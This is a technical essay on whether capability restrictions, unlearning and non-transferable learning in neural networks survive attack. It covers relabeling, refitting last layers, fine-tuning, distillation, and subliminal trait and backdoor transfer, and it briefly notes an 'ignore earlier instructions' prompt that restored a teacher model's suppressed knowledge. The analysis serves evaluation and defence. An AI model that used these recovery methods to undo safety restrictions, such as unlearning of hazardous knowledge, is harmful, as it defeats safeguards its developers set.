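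Suppose there are two features, each equal to +1 or −1, and the label is 1 when they match and 0 when they differ. If the four combinations are equally common, the features determine the label completely, so the mutual information between the features and the label is 1 bit. The best linear last layer, scored by $-\log p$, ignores the features and gives each label a probability of 0.5, so the usable information is 0. But a straight line can still classify three of the four combinations correctly by separating one from the rest. Zero usable information in this sense therefore doesn't guarantee chance-level accuracy, and a developer should measure both usable information and accuracy. An attacker who multiplies the two features gets a new feature that determines the label exactly.

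That multiplication shows how the two kinds of information differ. Processing the features cannot increase their mutual information with the label, but it can increase their usable information, as decryption does. An attacker who retrains the earlier layers may therefore produce features that make usable some information the old last layer could not use. Low usable information for last layers limits only attackers who leave the features unchanged.

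Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues bound the gap between its value on a sample and its true value by a term for the complexity of $V$ plus

$$2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled examples and $B$ the largest size of $\log p$. With 10,000 labelled R images, no probability below 1% and $\delta = 0.05$, this term is about 0.23 in natural-log units, where complete knowledge of the digit is worth 2.30. The theorem assumes that the developer has found the best predictor in $V$ for the sample. A poorly trained one makes the information look smaller than it is, which errs in the direction that flatters the restriction.

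### Relabeling and the domain adaptation bound

Let $R^+$ be the domain with the same inputs as $R$ and every label shifted by one. $R$ and $R^+$ have the same divergence from $A$, so their bounds can differ only through $\lambda$. But $\lambda$ can be near 0 for both if the architecture can represent the distinction between $A$ and $R$, since one network can fit $A$ and the true labels on $R$, and another can fit $A$ and the shifted labels. Those two networks agree on $A$ and disagree throughout $R$, so half the divergence is nearly 1 and both bounds are vacuous.

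A bound for one labelling therefore says little about another. The only general link is that no answer can be right under both, so

$$\varepsilon_R(h) + \varepsilon_{R^+}(h) \geq 1.$$

With two labels, a model's error and its error after the labels are swapped sum to exactly 1. A certificate that the model has an error of at least 0.95 on R would therefore also prove that the swapped model is at least 95% accurate on R.

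The theory behind DSO has this problem. Wang, Chi and colleagues prove an upper bound on their network's loss against the *shifted* labels, for domains that contain the same inputs as A in different proportions. They correctly take a small loss on the shifted labels as a guarantee of failure on the true ones. But if a network has learned the shifted labels well, an attacker can correct its answers by subtracting one from each predicted label.

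Statisticians call the situation in which two domains share their inputs and differ in their label probabilities *posterior drift*. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, ask how much examples from one such domain help with the other. Their examples include crowdsourcing, where many careless answers supplement a few expert ones. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ has label 1 in the domain of interest, and $\tilde\eta(x)$ the same probability in the other domain. They assume that

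$$\left(\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \geq 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \left|\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \geq C\left|\eta(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|^{\gamma}.$$

Under the first condition, the likelier label is the same in both domains. The exponent $\gamma$ in the second describes how much weaker the signal in the other domain may be. For inputs with $d$ features and label probabilities of smoothness $\beta$ (between 0 and 1), $n$ examples from the other domain are worth roughly

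$$n^{(2\beta + d)/(2\gamma\beta + d)}$$

examples from the domain of interest. With two features, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, a million of them are worth about 10,000. With $\gamma = 1$ they keep their full value, up to constants.

A model with swapped answers breaks the first condition, because $\tilde\eta = 1 - \eta$ is on the opposite side of one half from $\eta$. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this model, even though its answers are as informative as correct ones. An attacker can use a few correct labels to detect the swap and reverse it, after which the conditions hold with $\gamma = 1$. A developer who wants to leave little usable information should aim for answers that are close to random, which correspond to a large $\gamma$.

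### What happens when attackers refit the last layer

In their NTLBench tests on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, Hong and colleagues also trained only the last layer on labelled R images, starting from either random weights or the layer's released weights.

| Accuracy on R (%) | New last layer | Released last layer, trained further | All weights (best attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 9.6 | 10.2 | 37.8 |
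| CUTI-domain | 9.7 | 10.6 | 15.9 |
| H-NTL | 9.7 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| SOPHON | 16.8 | 24.5 | 72.9 |
| CUPI-domain | 12.1 | 11.0 | 58.4 |

Training a new last layer leaves accuracy between 10% and 17% for all five methods, while retraining all the weights recovers far more for every method except CUTI-domain. This suggests that the restriction removed class information from the final features but left it in earlier layers. The CUTI-domain results are also consistent with this, because the best attack with unlabelled R images, which can retrain earlier layers, raised its accuracy to 63.8%.

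The SOPHON row shows that the attack's result can't be used to measure the information in the features, because the attack did not find the best last layer. The released network scored 24.8% on R, so at least one last layer on those features achieves 24.8%, but the attack that started from scratch found one that achieves only 16.8%. Even a new last layer trained on A alone, with no R images, reached 23.3%.

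The same may be true of the other four. Their restrictions tend to squeeze the R features into a tight cluster. If the classes still differ slightly within that cluster, a new last layer needs very large weights to magnify the differences, and 50 epochs of ordinary training may not produce them. An attacker could instead subtract the average feature and rescale the result, which takes no labels, but none of the labelled attacks in NTLBench does this. Fitting a linear last layer with cross-entropy is a convex problem, with no false minima, so a more careful attacker could come close to the lowest possible training loss.

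Deng and colleagues obtained a very different result for the original method. In their experiment with ImageNette as A and CIFAR-10 as R, a new last layer reached these accuracies on R after twenty epochs of training:

| Features from | Accuracy on R (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.5 |
| Network restricted by the original method | 56.2 |
| Network restricted by SOPHON | 10.4 |

The restricted network's features were better for the restricted task than an unrestricted network's. One plausible explanation is that the restriction training used labelled CIFAR-10 images, which the unrestricted network had never seen, and that learning to get them wrong taught the restricted network something about how the classes differ. The restricted network's 10.3% accuracy at release did not reveal how useful its features were.

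SOPHON's features were almost useless to a new last layer. For the first ten epochs, accuracy stayed at 10.0% in all five repetitions, which is what a network scores on the balanced CIFAR-10 test set if it gives every image the same label. This is better evidence of degradation than the 10.0% accuracy at release, though a collapsed cluster of features could also produce it.

### Reporting degradation

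Chance-level accuracy after relabeling is stronger evidence of degradation than low accuracy alone. Chance here means the share of the most common label, which for ten classes is 10% only if the classes are balanced. A score of 2% on R is reason to suspect that the model's answers are still informative. Developers should therefore report the accuracy of the best relabeling, chosen on one set of labelled R examples and tested on another, because the best of many relabelings will look good by luck on the examples used to choose it.

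For a model whose weights are public, the developer should also refit the last layer on rescaled features and train it until the loss stops falling. If the refit layer does worse than the released one, it is not a valid test. Fitting a last layer to an ordinary network's features, as Deng and colleagues did, gives a baseline for measuring how much the restriction removed.

A model that passes these tests can't be easily repaired by changing only its outputs or last layer. Fine-tuning could still restore it quickly, since Rosati and colleagues construct a model whose features carry no information about the labels but which recovers in a single step.

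## Does a student distilled from a degraded model inherit the degradation?

A student that closely copies a degraded model on inputs resembling R must also do badly on R, and domain adaptation theory can prove this without any assumption about λ. The proof gives no useful guarantee when the student copies the model only on allowed inputs. However, students sometimes pick up a teacher's traits even from unrelated data.

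### A bound for imitators

Let $t$ be the degraded teacher and $s$ a student trained to imitate it on the inputs Q. If the teacher gets an R input wrong, then either the student also gets it wrong or the two disagree:

$$\varepsilon_R(t) \leq \varepsilon_R(s) + \varepsilon_R(s,t).$$

If both networks belong to $H$, their disagreement on R exceeds their disagreement on Q by at most half the divergence between Q and R. Substituting and rearranging gives

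$$\varepsilon_R(s) \geq \varepsilon_R(t) - \varepsilon_Q(s,t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_Q, D_R).$$

Ben-David and colleagues use both steps in their proof, but apply them to the best joint predictor $h^*$ instead of a teacher. Their version needs λ because it compares right answers in two domains. The argument here uses right answers only for R, and on Q it compares the student only with the teacher.

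Suppose the teacher gets half of R wrong, the student disagrees with it on 3% of Q, and half the divergence between Q and R is 0.05. The student's error on R is then at least 0.50 − 0.03 − 0.05 = 0.42. If Q is instead the allowed domain and half the divergence is 0.45, the lower bound falls to 0.02, which almost any student would satisfy.

The second case is the usual one for deep networks. If $H$ contains a network that matches the teacher on Q and gets all of R right, the disagreement between that network and the teacher makes half the divergence at least as large as the teacher's error on R, so the lower limit is zero or less. For the digit readers, half the divergence is at least 0.658, so the lower limit on the student's MNIST error is at most 0.883 − 0.658 = 0.225, even if the student copied the restricted network perfectly on MNIST-M.

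A developer can avoid the divergence altogether if a known share $p$ of Q comes from R. Disagreement on R is then at most the disagreement on Q divided by $p$, so

$$\varepsilon_R(s) \geq \varepsilon_R(t) - \varepsilon_Q(s,t)/p.$$

If half of Q is drawn from R and the student disagrees with the degraded model on 3% of Q, the student's error is at least 0.44, whatever its architecture. If only 1% of Q is drawn from R, that 3% could include every R input, so no minimum error is guaranteed.

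The student also inherits any resistance to relabeling. Applying the same relabeling to two networks' answers cannot make them disagree more often, so both inequalities still hold if we replace the error on each side with the lowest error after relabeling. But if the teacher always answers "true label plus one", a faithful student does the same, and an attacker can correct the student's answers as easily as the teacher's.

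For a language model, the input is a passage of text and the label is the next token, the word or word fragment that follows. Distillation usually minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. If this divergence averages $k$ (in natural-log units) on R, then by Pinsker's inequality the two models' probabilities for the right token differ by at most $\sqrt{k/2}$ on average. For example, if $k$ is 0.02, the student's probability for the right token is on average at most 0.10 higher than the teacher's.

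### What breaks the tie

The theory is more useful for distillation than for fine-tuning because a distilling attacker tries to keep $\varepsilon_Q(s,t)$, the student's disagreement with the teacher on Q, small. Someone who fine-tunes the released weights has no reason to keep the model's old answers. A certificate for distillation would cover every student in $H$ that disagrees with the teacher on at most a stated fraction of Q. An attacker can train a student outside this set in several ways.

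The most direct way for a student to avoid inheriting the degradation is to train on true R labels. If the student learns to answer 96% of R correctly while the teacher gets half of it wrong, the two disagree on at least 46% of R. The inequality still holds, but the disagreement is too large for it to guarantee that the student is degraded. A second teacher that is good at R has the same effect, since the attacker can copy the degraded teacher on A and the second on R.

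A pretrained student may improve on its teacher without either. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied students that predict a number and have a squared-error loss. The student keeps its pretrained features and fits a last layer to the teacher's answers. Suppose that some last layer would give exactly the right answers and that training finds the best fit to the teacher. Then, on the inputs used for training,

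$$\text{student error} \leq \text{teacher error} - \text{misfit},$$

where the misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. The set of functions the student can produce is convex, and the trained student is the point in that set closest to the teacher. Since the true function is also in the set, a version of Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality.

If the teacher's error is 0.50 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.40. The triangle inequality, applied to the square roots of these quantities, gives a lower bound of $(\sqrt{0.50} - \sqrt{0.10})^2 = 0.15$. The student can improve on the teacher only where it fails to imitate it, so the result is compatible with the distillation bound.

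Charikar and colleagues wanted to explain an experiment by Burns and colleagues in which GPT-4, trained on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, outperformed GPT-2. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that, in a simple nonlinear model, a student can learn easy features from its teacher and use its own pretraining for harder ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives related inequalities without requiring a convex set or a student that can represent the true function.

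These results may matter less for a deliberately degraded teacher than for a weak one. A weak model's mistakes are often irregular, and a student with good features can't easily reproduce them. Non-transferable learning tends to produce a teacher that gives every R input the same answer. The student's last layer can copy that constant answer exactly, so the misfit is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

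### Students of non-transferable teachers

*When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* tests whether students inherit the degradation when they are trained without real images. A generator produces images on which the student and teacher disagree, and the student learns to match the teacher on them. The experiments cover two pairs of domains with shared classes, two network families and three distillation methods.

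All twelve plain students scored between 9.9% and 11.8% on R, close to their teachers' 10%. Four of them had also learned nothing about A, so their failure on R isn't evidence that they inherited the degradation. The other eight scored between 38% and 89% on A. The table gives accuracy on A and then on R for three of the combinations. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| A and R (distillation method) | Teacher | Plain student | A-like images only | Full method |
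|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN and MNIST-M (DFQ) | 94.3 / 9.9 | 89.2 / 9.9 | 88.9 / 11.1 | 89.3 / 12.9 |
| SVHN and MNIST-M (NAYER) | 94.4 / 9.9 | 84.4 / 10.0 | 89.2 / 39.1 | 87.0 / 40.0 |
| CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (DFQ) | 90.8 / 10.4 | 52.5 / 11.8 | 68.0 / 22.5 | 66.2 / 51.6 |

The plain students copied the teachers' failure because the generator came to produce images resembling R. It was trained to produce images on which the student's and teacher's outputs differed, and for a student that had learned only A, they differed most on images resembling R. Many of the networks also store average statistics of their training images, and the generator matched its images to those statistics, which reflected both A and R. Q therefore came to resemble R, as it must for the bound to be informative, although nobody supplied an R image.

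In the last two columns, the student learned only from images that seemed to belong to A. With this filtering alone, accuracy on R ranged from 10% to 40% across the twelve combinations. The full method also trained the student to differ from the teacher on R-like images, and accuracy ranged from 13% to 52%. In the bound, filtering increases the divergence between Q and R, and the extra training increases the disagreement between student and teacher.

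The paper is about how to distil safely from an untrusted teacher, but its results also apply to someone trying to remove a restriction. None of these students had R labels, so their accuracy on R must have come from what they learned about A, since the two domains share their classes. Someone who learns to recognise ships in one collection of photographs will recognise many in another. Degrading the teacher therefore can't prevent students from learning a restricted skill if they largely learn it by learning the allowed one.

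### Distilling after unlearning

A developer can also use distillation as a defence. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed an ability in a language model and then trained a new model on its outputs. They hoped the student would copy the suppressed model's behaviour without the hidden knowledge that lets such a model recover the ability quickly.

In the first, idealised test, one model with 100 million parameters learned from equal amounts of English and Korean text, and another, the oracle, learned from English alone. Two students were then trained to imitate the oracle on both languages. One started from random weights and the other from the bilingual model's weights. After training, both matched the oracle's outputs almost exactly.

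Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned each student and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result for the attacker at each step. The student that started from the bilingual weights relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights relearned it at about the oracle's speed. A second experiment, restricting multiplication and division, showed the same pattern.

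The distillation bound applies equally to both students because they agreed with the same teacher on the same text. It correctly implies that both were poor at Korean when training ended, but it doesn't show which one would recover quickly. A student can therefore inherit high error on R and still recover quickly, depending on its starting weights.

An oracle would not be available in practice, so the next experiment used teachers trained with three standard unlearning methods. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to give all tokens equal probability on restricted text. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, near the 12.45 of a uniform guess over a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, but raised the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. Randomly initialized students then learned from these teachers on an equal mixture of English and Korean.

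The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, and some came close to a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The weakest arithmetic result came from a student whose teacher had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction but still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right. MaxEnt's arithmetic teacher kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and got 1.3% of multiplication and division problems right. A student can inherit the unwanted ability its teacher still has as well as the restriction, so the quality of the original restriction matters.

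Training a fresh student is expensive. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to remove, and $\beta$ scales the noise. More damage made the model more resistant but required more distillation to restore the allowed ability. At its strongest, the method (called UNDO) matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

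The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion parameters. The restricted domain was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge. UNDO slowed relearning more than unlearning alone did, but other defences offered a similar trade-off between resistance and general ability. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 0.55 to 0.49. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the value that had worked well on the small models, it fell to 0.25, the score expected from guessing among four options.

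Lee and colleagues blame insufficient training, since they distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% as many as Gemma was pretrained on. This explanation is plausible but untested at this scale. They also distilled on general web text, encyclopedia articles and synthetic conversations rather than a mixture with a large share from R. The bound therefore gives little assurance that the student copied the teacher's ignorance on hazardous questions, and the evidence for inheritance there comes from experiments.

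Two more recent methods also train restrictions into a student. In *DUET* (2026), the teacher is an ordinary model with an instruction to avoid certain knowledge, and the student learns to behave the same way without the instruction. On 500 questions about Harry Potter, the instruction reduced the teacher's score from 39.99 to 4.52. A prompt to ignore earlier instructions raised the teacher's score back to 37.62, while the student's stayed low. The student's restriction was harder to remove because there was no instruction to override, but this test did not change any weights.

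*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) did test retraining on models that take images as well as text. Fine-tuning on 20% of the forgotten images raised accuracy on questions about them from 29.3% to only 30.6%.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning seems at first to conflict with a bound that depends on Q resembling R. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with, say, cats. They then have it continue sequences of numbers and discard any output that contains anything else. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes names cats as its favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned them.

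Subliminal learning is consistent with the bound. Two language models can easily give the same outputs on number sequences and different outputs on questions about animals, so half the divergence between those kinds of input is close to 1. The bound then holds whether or not the student shares the teacher's preference. Subliminal learning shows that a student can inherit a trait even when the theory doesn't guarantee it.

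Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student sharing a starting point. If the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student's initial model, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, even on unrelated inputs, moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's alteration. Membership of $H$ doesn't capture this, because it doesn't depend on a network's starting weights.

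*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share initial weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that it does not. They trained many teachers and students from small language models and counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student.

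| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

These results show that a shared origin helps a lot in this setting but isn't necessary. When students instead learned from the teacher's full probabilities on text the students had generated, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

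The effect can also be fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) traces much of it to the few tokens on which teachers with different preferences would diverge. Nief and colleagues found that a student's rate of mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when training and testing used the same system prompt, but only to 12.9% when they removed the prompt at test time. They saw no transfer when they updated all the weights, but Tang and colleagues did see transfer, so this result probably depends on the training settings.

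Preferences are a poor stand-in for capabilities, but a few experiments are more relevant to restrictions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work in which students acquired backdoors and the ability to predict another network's outputs. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) used MNIST networks with one set of outputs for digits and another for signals unrelated to the task. They concluded that transfer depends on teacher and student having compatible output layers and does not require closely matched initial weights.

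A developer who distils an unlearned model should therefore consider whether hidden knowledge of R could reach the student through the teacher's outputs on other inputs. In Lee and colleagues' small-model experiments, some students with random starting weights relearned R almost as slowly as models that had never seen it, so little hidden knowledge had probably reached them. A student that starts from the teacher's ancestor would be riskier, because it may keep old knowledge in its weights and because subliminal transfer is often stronger in that case.

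### Stopping a student from copying allowed skills

Research on "anti-distillation" usually tries to let a capable model's customers benefit from its answers while competitors gain little by training on them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states this aim as a large loss of accuracy for the student and a small one for the teacher on the same task. The developer of a restricted model, by contrast, wants the student to remain poor at R and may be content for it to learn A.

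The theory that helps with a restricted skill works against the protection of an allowed one. On A, the triangle inequality gives

$$\varepsilon_A(s) \leq \varepsilon_A(t) + \varepsilon_A(s,t).$$

If the teacher is wrong on 5% of A and the student disagrees with it on 3%, the student is wrong on at most 8%. An owner who keeps the teacher accurate can therefore protect its skill only by making it hard to imitate, so anti-distillation fails if the student imitates the teacher faithfully. If the owner has instead restricted the teacher's skill, faithful imitation passes the restriction on to the student.

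Most recent defenses against distillation change the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) edits the structure of the reasoning, and *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes its style, because earlier work had found that distilled models gain much of their reasoning ability by copying style. *DistillGuard* (2026) tests paraphrasing, which gives the student a noisier version of the teacher's output. The student can still learn something from a correct final answer, so these methods may increase the number of queries an attacker needs without preventing a good copy.

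Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, examined antidistillation sampling, which favours tokens expected to harm a student's performance. On school mathematics problems, it reduced student accuracy by about 40% while reducing the teacher's by 20%. That evaluation assumed an attacker who asked each question once and trained on the answers unchanged. Simple clean-up of the collected text, without further queries, raised student accuracy significantly. Libon and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims resistance to specify the number of queries, the number of distinct questions and the kinds of access the attacker has.

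Non-transferable learning can serve both aims by accident. In the data-free experiments, plain students scored 5 to 88 percentage points below their teachers on A. The paper proposes non-transferable learning as a defence against model theft. But filtering the synthetic images raised accuracy on A in most combinations, and often on R as well. A developer who saw only the plain students might have concluded that both the allowed skill and the restricted one were safe from copying.

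## How many labelled examples does recovery take?

Transfer learning theory includes true lower bounds on error for learners that have labelled examples from both domains. These bounds also imply that a restriction can at most remove what an attacker could learn about R from A. The attacker can still learn R from R labels alone. The bounds do not certify any released model, because they depend on the number of training examples and don't account for what the weights already contain.

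### The transfer exponent

A predictor's *excess error* on a domain is its error minus the lowest error that any member of $H$ achieves there. Write $\mathcal{E}_A(h)$ and $\mathcal{E}_R(h)$ for the excess errors of $h$ on the two domains. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, call $\rho$ a *transfer exponent* from A to R if some constant $C$ satisfies

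$$C\,\mathcal{E}_A(h) \geq \mathcal{E}_R(h)^{\rho} \quad \text{for every } h \in H.$$

Equivalently, $\mathcal{E}_R(h)$ is at most $(C\,\mathcal{E}_A(h))^{1/\rho}$. The smallest valid $\rho$ measures how slowly this limit falls as error on A falls. If $\rho$ is 1, halving the error on A halves the limit. If $\rho$ is 4, an attacker must cut the error on A by a factor of 10,000 to cut the limit by a factor of 10.

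A simplified version of one of their examples shows how a large exponent can arise. Suppose the right answer changes at 0 in both domains, but A has very few inputs just above 0. A rule whose threshold is too high by $t$ misclassifies a fraction $t$ of R but only $t^4$ of A. A threshold of 0.1 then has an error of 0.1 on R and 0.0001 on A, so a learner with only A data would have very few examples that expose the mistake. In the opposite direction, from R to A, the exponent is 1. The HΔH-divergence can't show this difference because it is symmetric.

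The divergence can also be large when the exponent is small. In one example, A's inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, R's are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer changes at 0.5 in both. The thresholds 0 and 1 disagree on half of A and all of R, so half the divergence is at least 0.5. The domain adaptation theorem therefore allows a threshold that is perfect on A to get half of R wrong. But every threshold's error on R is at most twice its error on A, so $\rho$ is 1 and a threshold that is perfect on A is also perfect on R.

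### The minimax rate

The best achievable error also depends on how noisy the labels are. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe the noise in each domain by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If $h^*$ is the best rule in $H$ for a domain $D$, they require

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) \neq h^*(x)] \leq c\,\mathcal{E}_D(h)^{\beta}$$

for some constant $c$. When $\beta$ is 1, a rule that often disagrees with the best one must also have a much higher error, which makes the best rule easier to find. This holds, for instance, if $H$ contains a rule that makes no mistakes. When $\beta$ is 0, the condition is always true and imposes nothing.

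Let $n_A$ and $n_R$ be the numbers of labelled examples from each domain, and $d$ the VC dimension of $H$. Up to constants and logarithms, the best excess error on R that a learner can guarantee is

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{d}{n_A}\right)^{1/((2-\beta_A)\rho)},\ \left(\frac{d}{n_R}\right)^{1/(2-\beta_R)}\right\}.$$

This is a *minimax* rate, meaning it describes the best learner's performance on the worst pair of domains satisfying the conditions. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that some learner achieves it without knowing $\rho$. They also prove that for every learner there is a pair of domains on which, with probability at least about 2%, the error is at least a constant times this rate. The lower bound assumes that $\rho$ is at least 1 and both $\beta$s are below 1. The later *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2026) covers the low-noise case $\beta = 1$ and bounds the expected error.

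Suppose $d$ is 100, the attacker has a million labelled A examples, and $\beta$ is 1 in both domains. Then $d/n_A$ is 0.0001. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Transfer exponent | Error on R from the A data | R labels that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

The last column is $d\,(n_A/d)^{1/\rho}$. With an exponent of 4, a million A examples are equivalent to only a thousand R examples. In the noisiest case, where both $\beta$s are 0, this column stays the same, but the error in the last row rises from 0.1 to about 0.32.

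### The from-scratch ceiling, counted in labels

A larger $\rho$ makes the A data less useful but leaves the R term unchanged. An attacker who wants an excess error of $e$ on R therefore never needs more than about

$$n_R \approx \frac{d}{e^{\,2-\beta_R}}$$

labelled R examples. With $d = 100$ and low noise, that is 1,000 labels for an error of 0.1 and 10,000 for an error of 0.01. This is the statistical form of the from-scratch ceiling.

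The same limit appears when the best rule for A is not the best for R. Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh (2023), in *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning*, let the best A rule have an excess error of up to $\alpha$ on R and prove that the A term becomes

$$\left(\frac{d}{n_A}\right)^{1/((2-\beta_A)\rho)} + \alpha.$$

Even unlimited A data may then leave an error of $\alpha$, but the R term does not change. For regression with several outputs, *Joint-Sparse Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Multi-Output Regression* (2026) proves a lower bound that rises as the domains become more different, up to the rate for learning from R alone.

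*Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) puts a number on how much the A data can contribute. In its linear model, $n_A$ examples from A are worth about $I$ examples from R, where

$$\frac{1}{I} = \frac{1}{n_A s^2} + \frac{\tau^2}{s^2}.$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the A signal and $\tau$ is the uncertainty about how the domains are related. If $s$ is 1 and $\tau$ is 0.1, 100 A examples are worth about 50 R examples. A million A examples are worth just under 100 R examples, and no number of A examples can be worth more than 100.

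The developer cannot raise the exponent $\rho$ by training the released model differently, because $\rho$ depends only on the two domains and on $H$. An attacker who has A data can discard the released model and train a new one on that data, which lowers the ceiling further. Wang and colleagues' ordinary digit reader scored 97.0% on MNIST after training only on MNIST-M. An attacker who has MNIST-M and would accept that accuracy needs no MNIST labels, however the developer restricted the released model.

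### When a few labels are enough

If a restriction is effective, the exponent bound shows little or no benefit from A data. Suppose $H$ contains a network that is as good as possible on A but fails on R. Its excess error is 0 on A and positive on R, so no finite $\rho$ satisfies the definition.

Hanneke and Kpotufe handle such cases in the 2026 paper by replacing the exponent with a function. Their *weak modulus* $\delta(e)$ is the largest excess error on R among predictors whose excess error on A is at most $e$. The restricted digit reader has an error of 0.108 on MNIST-M, so its excess error there is at most 0.108. On MNIST its error is 0.883 and the ordinary network's is 0.030, so its excess error there is at least $0.883 - 0.030 = 0.853$. Hence $\delta(0.108)$ is at least 0.853. An attacker who knows only that a network reads MNIST-M about this well can infer almost nothing about how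 well it reads MNIST.

Recovery may still need fewer R labels than learning from scratch. The paper also defines a *strong modulus*, which covers only predictors that pass a test on both domains. In some problems, a learner can use a few R labels to rule out the predictors that fail on R, then use the A data to find the best of the rest.

One of their examples makes this easy to calculate. Each input has two numbers, and the label is the first number plus noise of variance 1. In A the two numbers are always equal, while in R they vary independently. The learner may multiply either number by a constant.

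- A million A examples fix the constant to within about 0.001 but cannot show which number to use. The wrong choice gives an excess squared error of about 2 on R.
- A hundred R examples show which number to use, but estimating the constant from them leaves an excess error of about 0.01.
- With both sets, the learner can choose the number using R and the constant using A. The excess error is then about 0.000001.

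The choice between the digit readers is similar. The ordinary and restricted networks do almost equally well on MNIST-M, but ten labelled MNIST images would nearly always be enough to tell them apart. An attacker who could use A data to produce a short list of candidates like these would need far fewer labels than the ceiling.

This advantage does not always exist. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that the combined data never beat the better of the two sets, in this sense, when both the loss and the class of predictors are convex, as in ordinary linear regression. Neural networks do not generally form a convex class, so the theorem does not establish whether they can have this advantage. In the earlier interval example, A labels determine where the interval starts and R labels determine where it ends, so A data cannot reduce the number of R labels the attacker needs.

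### Transfer distance in linear models and small networks

Mousavi Kalan, Fabian and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Lower Bounds for Transfer Learning*, study predictors of numerical outputs instead of classifiers. They allow the right answers to differ between the domains, and their *transfer distance* measures by how much. For a linear model, it is the root-mean-square difference between the two true functions on R inputs. If $W_A$ and $W_R$ are the true weights and $\Sigma_R$ is the covariance of R inputs, the distance is

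$$\|\Sigma_R^{1/2}(W_A - W_R)^{\top}\|_F.$$

Suppose this distance can be as large as $\Delta$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance and $D$ roughly the number of free weights. For the linear model, the worst-case excess error of the best learner has three lower bounds:

| Transfer distance | Lower bound on excess error |
|---|---|
| Large: $\Delta^2 \geq \sigma^2 D \log 2 / n_R$ | $\sigma^2 D / (256\,n_R)$ |
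| Moderate | $\frac{\Delta^2}{100}\left[1 - 0.8\,n_R\Delta^2/(\sigma^2 D)\right]$ |
| Small: $\Delta^2 < \sigma^2 D / (2025\,(r n_A + n_R))$ | $\frac{\Delta^2}{1000} + \frac{6\,\sigma^2 D}{1000\,(r n_A + n_R)}$ |

The factor $r$ converts A examples into R examples. Only the bound for small distances contains $n_A$. At large distances, the bound has the same form as for learning from R alone. Mousavi Kalan and colleagues prove similar bounds for networks with one hidden layer, provided the learner already knows one of the two layers of weights.

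The constants make these bounds weak as certificates. Take a linear model with 101 inputs and one output, so that $D$ is 100, and let the noise variance be 1. For a large transfer distance, the bound keeps the excess error above 0.1 only for learners with three or fewer R labels. Actual recovery would take many more. Liu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning*, give the exact expected excess error of ordinary least squares trained on $n_R$ examples with $p$ inputs:

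$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n_R - p - 1}.$$

With $p = 101$, about 1,100 labels bring this down to 0.1. The minimum for the best learner is between 4 and 1,100, so a developer could claim as proved only that recovery takes at least 4 labels.

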